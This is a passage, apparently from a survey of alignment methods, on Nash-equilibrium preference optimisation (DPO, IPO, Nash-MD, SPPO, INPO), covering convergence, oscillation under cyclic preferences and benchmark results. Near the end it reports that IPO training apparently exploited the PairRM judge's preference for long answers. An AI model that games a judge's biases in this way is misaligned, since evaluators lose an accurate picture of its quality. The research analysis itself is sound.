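| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 56.7% |
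| DPO | 0.797 | 0.001 | 0.202 | 65.9% |
| IPO | 0.525 | 0.099 | 0.376 | 59.5% |
| Equilibrium with KL penalty | 0.281 | 0.198 | 0.521 | 53.6% |
| Equilibrium without penalty | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 50.0% |

DPO and IPO favour A because of its large win over B. An opponent that always answers with C exploits this, and both policies are easier to beat than the reference policy.

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player:

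J(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, π*. To find its form, fix the opponent at π*. The other player then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the reward of y is its win rate against π*. The reward-policy formula gives the best reply, and at equilibrium the best reply must be π* itself:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( P(y beats π*) / β ) / Z

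The unknown policy now appears on both sides of the equation, because the win rates on the right-hand side depend on it. If we had a reward, we could calculate that side directly. Here we have to start with a guess and improve it in rounds.

### Oscillation and collapse in repeated training

The simplest iteration puts the current policy on the right-hand side and calculates the next policy. This is the same as repeating IPO with a fixed reference policy and new comparisons between the current policy's own responses. When preferences form a cycle, the iteration can overshoot: if the current policy leans towards A, C does well against it, so the next policy leans too far towards C, and then B does well.

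Chen and colleagues work out when this happens for a three-way cycle. Let m be the amount by which each winner's share exceeds one half (0.4 in the 90% cycle). Let λ be the share of compared responses that come from the current policy, and let ρ measure how closely the reference policy follows the current one, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (replaced every round). Starting near the equilibrium, the policy oscillates and never settles if

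ρ² + m²λ² / (3β²) > 1.

With a fixed reference policy and only fresh responses, the 90% cycle is unstable for any β below 0.23. Drawing half the responses from a fixed source lowers that threshold to about 0.12. If the reference policy is replaced every round, the cycle is unstable at every β. A separate condition, which applies to all votes, guarantees that training settles. With a fixed reference policy and fresh responses, the 90% cycle meets this condition if β is above about 0.35.

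If the votes have no cycles and follow a consistent order of the kind described above, replacing the reference policy every round eventually puts nearly all the probability on the top response. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but nothing limits how far it moves in total. Xiong and colleagues gained accuracy by replacing the reference policy, but they ran only three rounds.

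Chen and colleagues find similar behaviour for repeated DPO. They applied the update formulas to tables of preference probabilities for 3,000 rounds, so their experiments don't show how soon a language model would oscillate or collapse.

### Nash-MD, SPPO and INPO

Three methods approach the equilibrium with smaller steps. If η is the step size, all three updates have the form

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) · log π_t(y) + ηβ · log π_ref(y) + η · P(y beats opponent) + constant.

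The first two terms keep the new policy near the current policy and the reference policy, and the third raises the probability of responses that beat the opponent.

| Method | Opponent | Penalty | Guarantee after T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of π_t and π_ref | β > 0 | Last policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)) |
| SPPO | π_t | β = 0 | Average of all policies approaches the equilibrium, with a gap of order 1/√T |
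| INPO | π_t | β > 0 | Last policy's KL divergence is at most 32C² / (β²(T + 1)) |

**Nash-MD**, from Munos and colleagues, uses an opponent whose probabilities are proportional to π_t^(1−ηβ) · π_ref^(ηβ). With a fixed step size, this opponent differs from the current policy, so an update that starts at the equilibrium usually moves away from it. The convergence guarantee therefore relies on steps that shrink over time. Sampling whole responses from this opponent is impractical for a language model, so the neural-network version approximates the opponent and trains by reinforcement learning.

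**SPPO** comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model compares all of them to estimate each response's win rate. Training then fits each log-ratio separately by least squares:

( log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − η · ( P(y beats π_t) − ½ ) )²

Unlike DPO's loss, this loss sets separate targets for the winning and losing responses, which makes training less likely to lower the probabilities of both. It approximates the normalising constant with η/2.

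The guarantee covers the average policy, and using that policy requires storing every policy and picking one at random for each response. Wu and colleagues use the last policy instead. In the three-way cycle, the last policy moves away from the equilibrium at any step size, because SPPO's update is the case ρ = 1 and λ = 1 above. Their experiments also used η = 1,000, whereas the theorem uses a step of order 1/√T. At η = 1,000, the target for a response with a 60% win rate is e^100 times its current probability, so training must stop far short of the target. *S-SPPO* (2026) calls the margin between the win rate and one half uncalibrated, and adjusts it for how similar the two responses are in meaning.

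**INPO** comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*. It avoids estimating win rates in the same way as IPO, with the current policy as μ. For each vote, the loss is

( g_t(y_w) − g_t(y_l) − η/2 )²,

where g_t(y) = log π(y) − ηβ · log π_ref(y) − (1 − ηβ) · log π_t(y). The proof needs both responses to be independent samples from π_t. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead chose the best and worst of eight, so the theorem doesn't cover the training they ran.

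In INPO's guarantee, C is at least 1 and grows with the largest allowed log-ratio. At β = 0.1, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds for Nash-MD and at least 32,000 for INPO. The SPPO and INPO experiments each ran for three rounds. INPO also has a guarantee for the average policy, with a gap of order 1/√T, which *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* reduces to order 1/T.

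### Do the gains come from handling cycles?

Zhang and colleagues compared three methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They took preference labels from either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a preference model that reads both responses together. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for response length.

| Method | Labels from | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
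| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

INPO beats iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 when a reward model labels the pairs. Those labels can't form a cycle, so cycles can't explain most of INPO's advantage. INPO's squared loss is a more likely reason, because each pair had a single fixed label and DPO handles unanimous labels badly. Replacing the reward model with a preference model adds another 5 points for INPO, but the preference model may simply be more accurate. Removing the penalty for moving away from the reference policy lowered INPO's score by only 1 point.

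Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge. A version with a mixture weight of 0.125 on the reference policy beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Pure self-play beat the RLHF model 48.9% of the time, and a policy trained only to beat the reference policy did so 14.8% of the time. The last result gives reason to doubt the goal of beating the reference policy, which IPO shares, although the researchers pursued it here with reinforcement learning. They caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't quite fair, because RLHF used a reward model and the other methods used a preference model.

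### Conversations and other long tasks

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues first posed the game in 2023, with each policy proposing a whole trajectory. Swamy and colleagues (2024) solved a multi-step version by self-play, using ordinary reinforcement learning for each update, and tested the method on robot and game tasks.

Shani and colleagues (2024) developed MTPO for conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. Munos and colleagues explain that MTPO has the same update rule as INPO and that its last policy converges to the penalised equilibrium. The guaranteed rate of convergence depends on the smallest non-zero probability under the reference policy, which is tiny for a language model, so the guaranteed rate may be very slow. Nash-MD's bound doesn't depend on this probability, but its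 proof covers single responses, not conversations.

The game doesn't correct votes for luck. An equilibrium policy favors the safe action over the earlier gamble because the safe action wins more votes, even though its average reward is lower. Even when the goal is to win votes, a loss that sums log-ratios over a conversation leaves out the luck term, because the win rate replaces the final reward in the identity.

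### How often real preferences cycle

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. If three equally large groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Preferences between policies can also form a cycle, even when the responses have a strict order. Munos and colleagues number nine responses from worst to best and define three policies that each choose among three responses with equal probability. The first chooses among 2, 4 and 9, the second among 1, 6 and 8, and the third among 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 5 times out of 9.

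These examples show that cycles are possible, but direct evidence of how common they are in votes on text is thin:

- Zhang and colleagues cite psychological experiments from 1954 and 1969 in which people made cyclic choices. Neither study was about judging text.
- They also note that preference models predict votes better than reward models, which get about 70% right. Cycles could cause this, but so could the advantage of reading both responses together.
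- Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. This is a result about a model of raters, not a count of real votes.
- Chen and colleagues obtained 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 with a strong consistent order from human ratings of responses. But they picked an attribute at random for each pair, such as helpfulness for one and another quality for the next, so changing the criterion could create a cycle.

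Dong and colleagues also show that a reward model can hide a cycle in preferences if it can't distinguish two of the responses. On joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot votes, they found that more detailed representations revealed more disagreement between the preferences and any single reward, and that an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest loss. With unlimited votes and perfect training, extra detail couldn't raise the lowest possible loss, because the model could ignore it. Even without cycles, votes that follow a different link function can cause this disagreement.

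Counting cycles in raw votes overstates how common real cycles are. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one vote, a quarter of such triples form a cycle by chance. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, 13% still do. A developer should therefore collect repeated votes on each pair. In a real cycle where each response beats the next with two-thirds of the vote, about 30 votes per pair would identify all three majorities roughly nine times out of ten.

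### Is win rate the right goal?

Maximising win rate can lower average reward. Munos and colleagues give an example with Bradley-Terry votes, where three responses have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Suppose a policy must choose the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing those two earns 0.73 on average, more than the third response's 0.69, but the third response wins 50.5% of votes against the mixture. They use the example to argue for optimising preferences rather than rewards, but someone who cares about the size of a benefit could use it to argue for rewards.

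An option's equilibrium probability can also depend on comparisons between other options. In the unequal cycle, C gets the highest probability because A beats B by so much. If A's share of the vote against B fell from 90% to 60% and the votes involving C stayed the same, C's probability in the equilibrium without a penalty would fall from 0.57 to 0.25.

Munos and colleagues see the mixture as a strength when people disagree. In their example, the preferences of three groups of nearly equal size form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives each response about a third of the probability. A policy that maximised a fitted reward would choose one response every time, and a slight change in group sizes would switch it to another. However, this contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. The fitted rewards are nearly equal, so even at β = 0.1 the DPO policy would stay spread over all three responses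 if the groups were slightly imbalanced. A mixture also doesn't give each person the response they prefer, because the policy picks at random without knowing who is asking.

A win rate depends on the judge. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with IPO and with SPPO for three rounds, using labels from a small preference model, PairRM. According to PairRM, IPO's final model beat SPPO's. But with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and an adjustment for length, IPO won 20.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons and SPPO won 28.5%. IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's 2,163, and Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long answers. IPO's adjusted win rate fell in each round after the first, so more training on PairRM's labels was making the model worse by GPT-4 Turbo's judgment.
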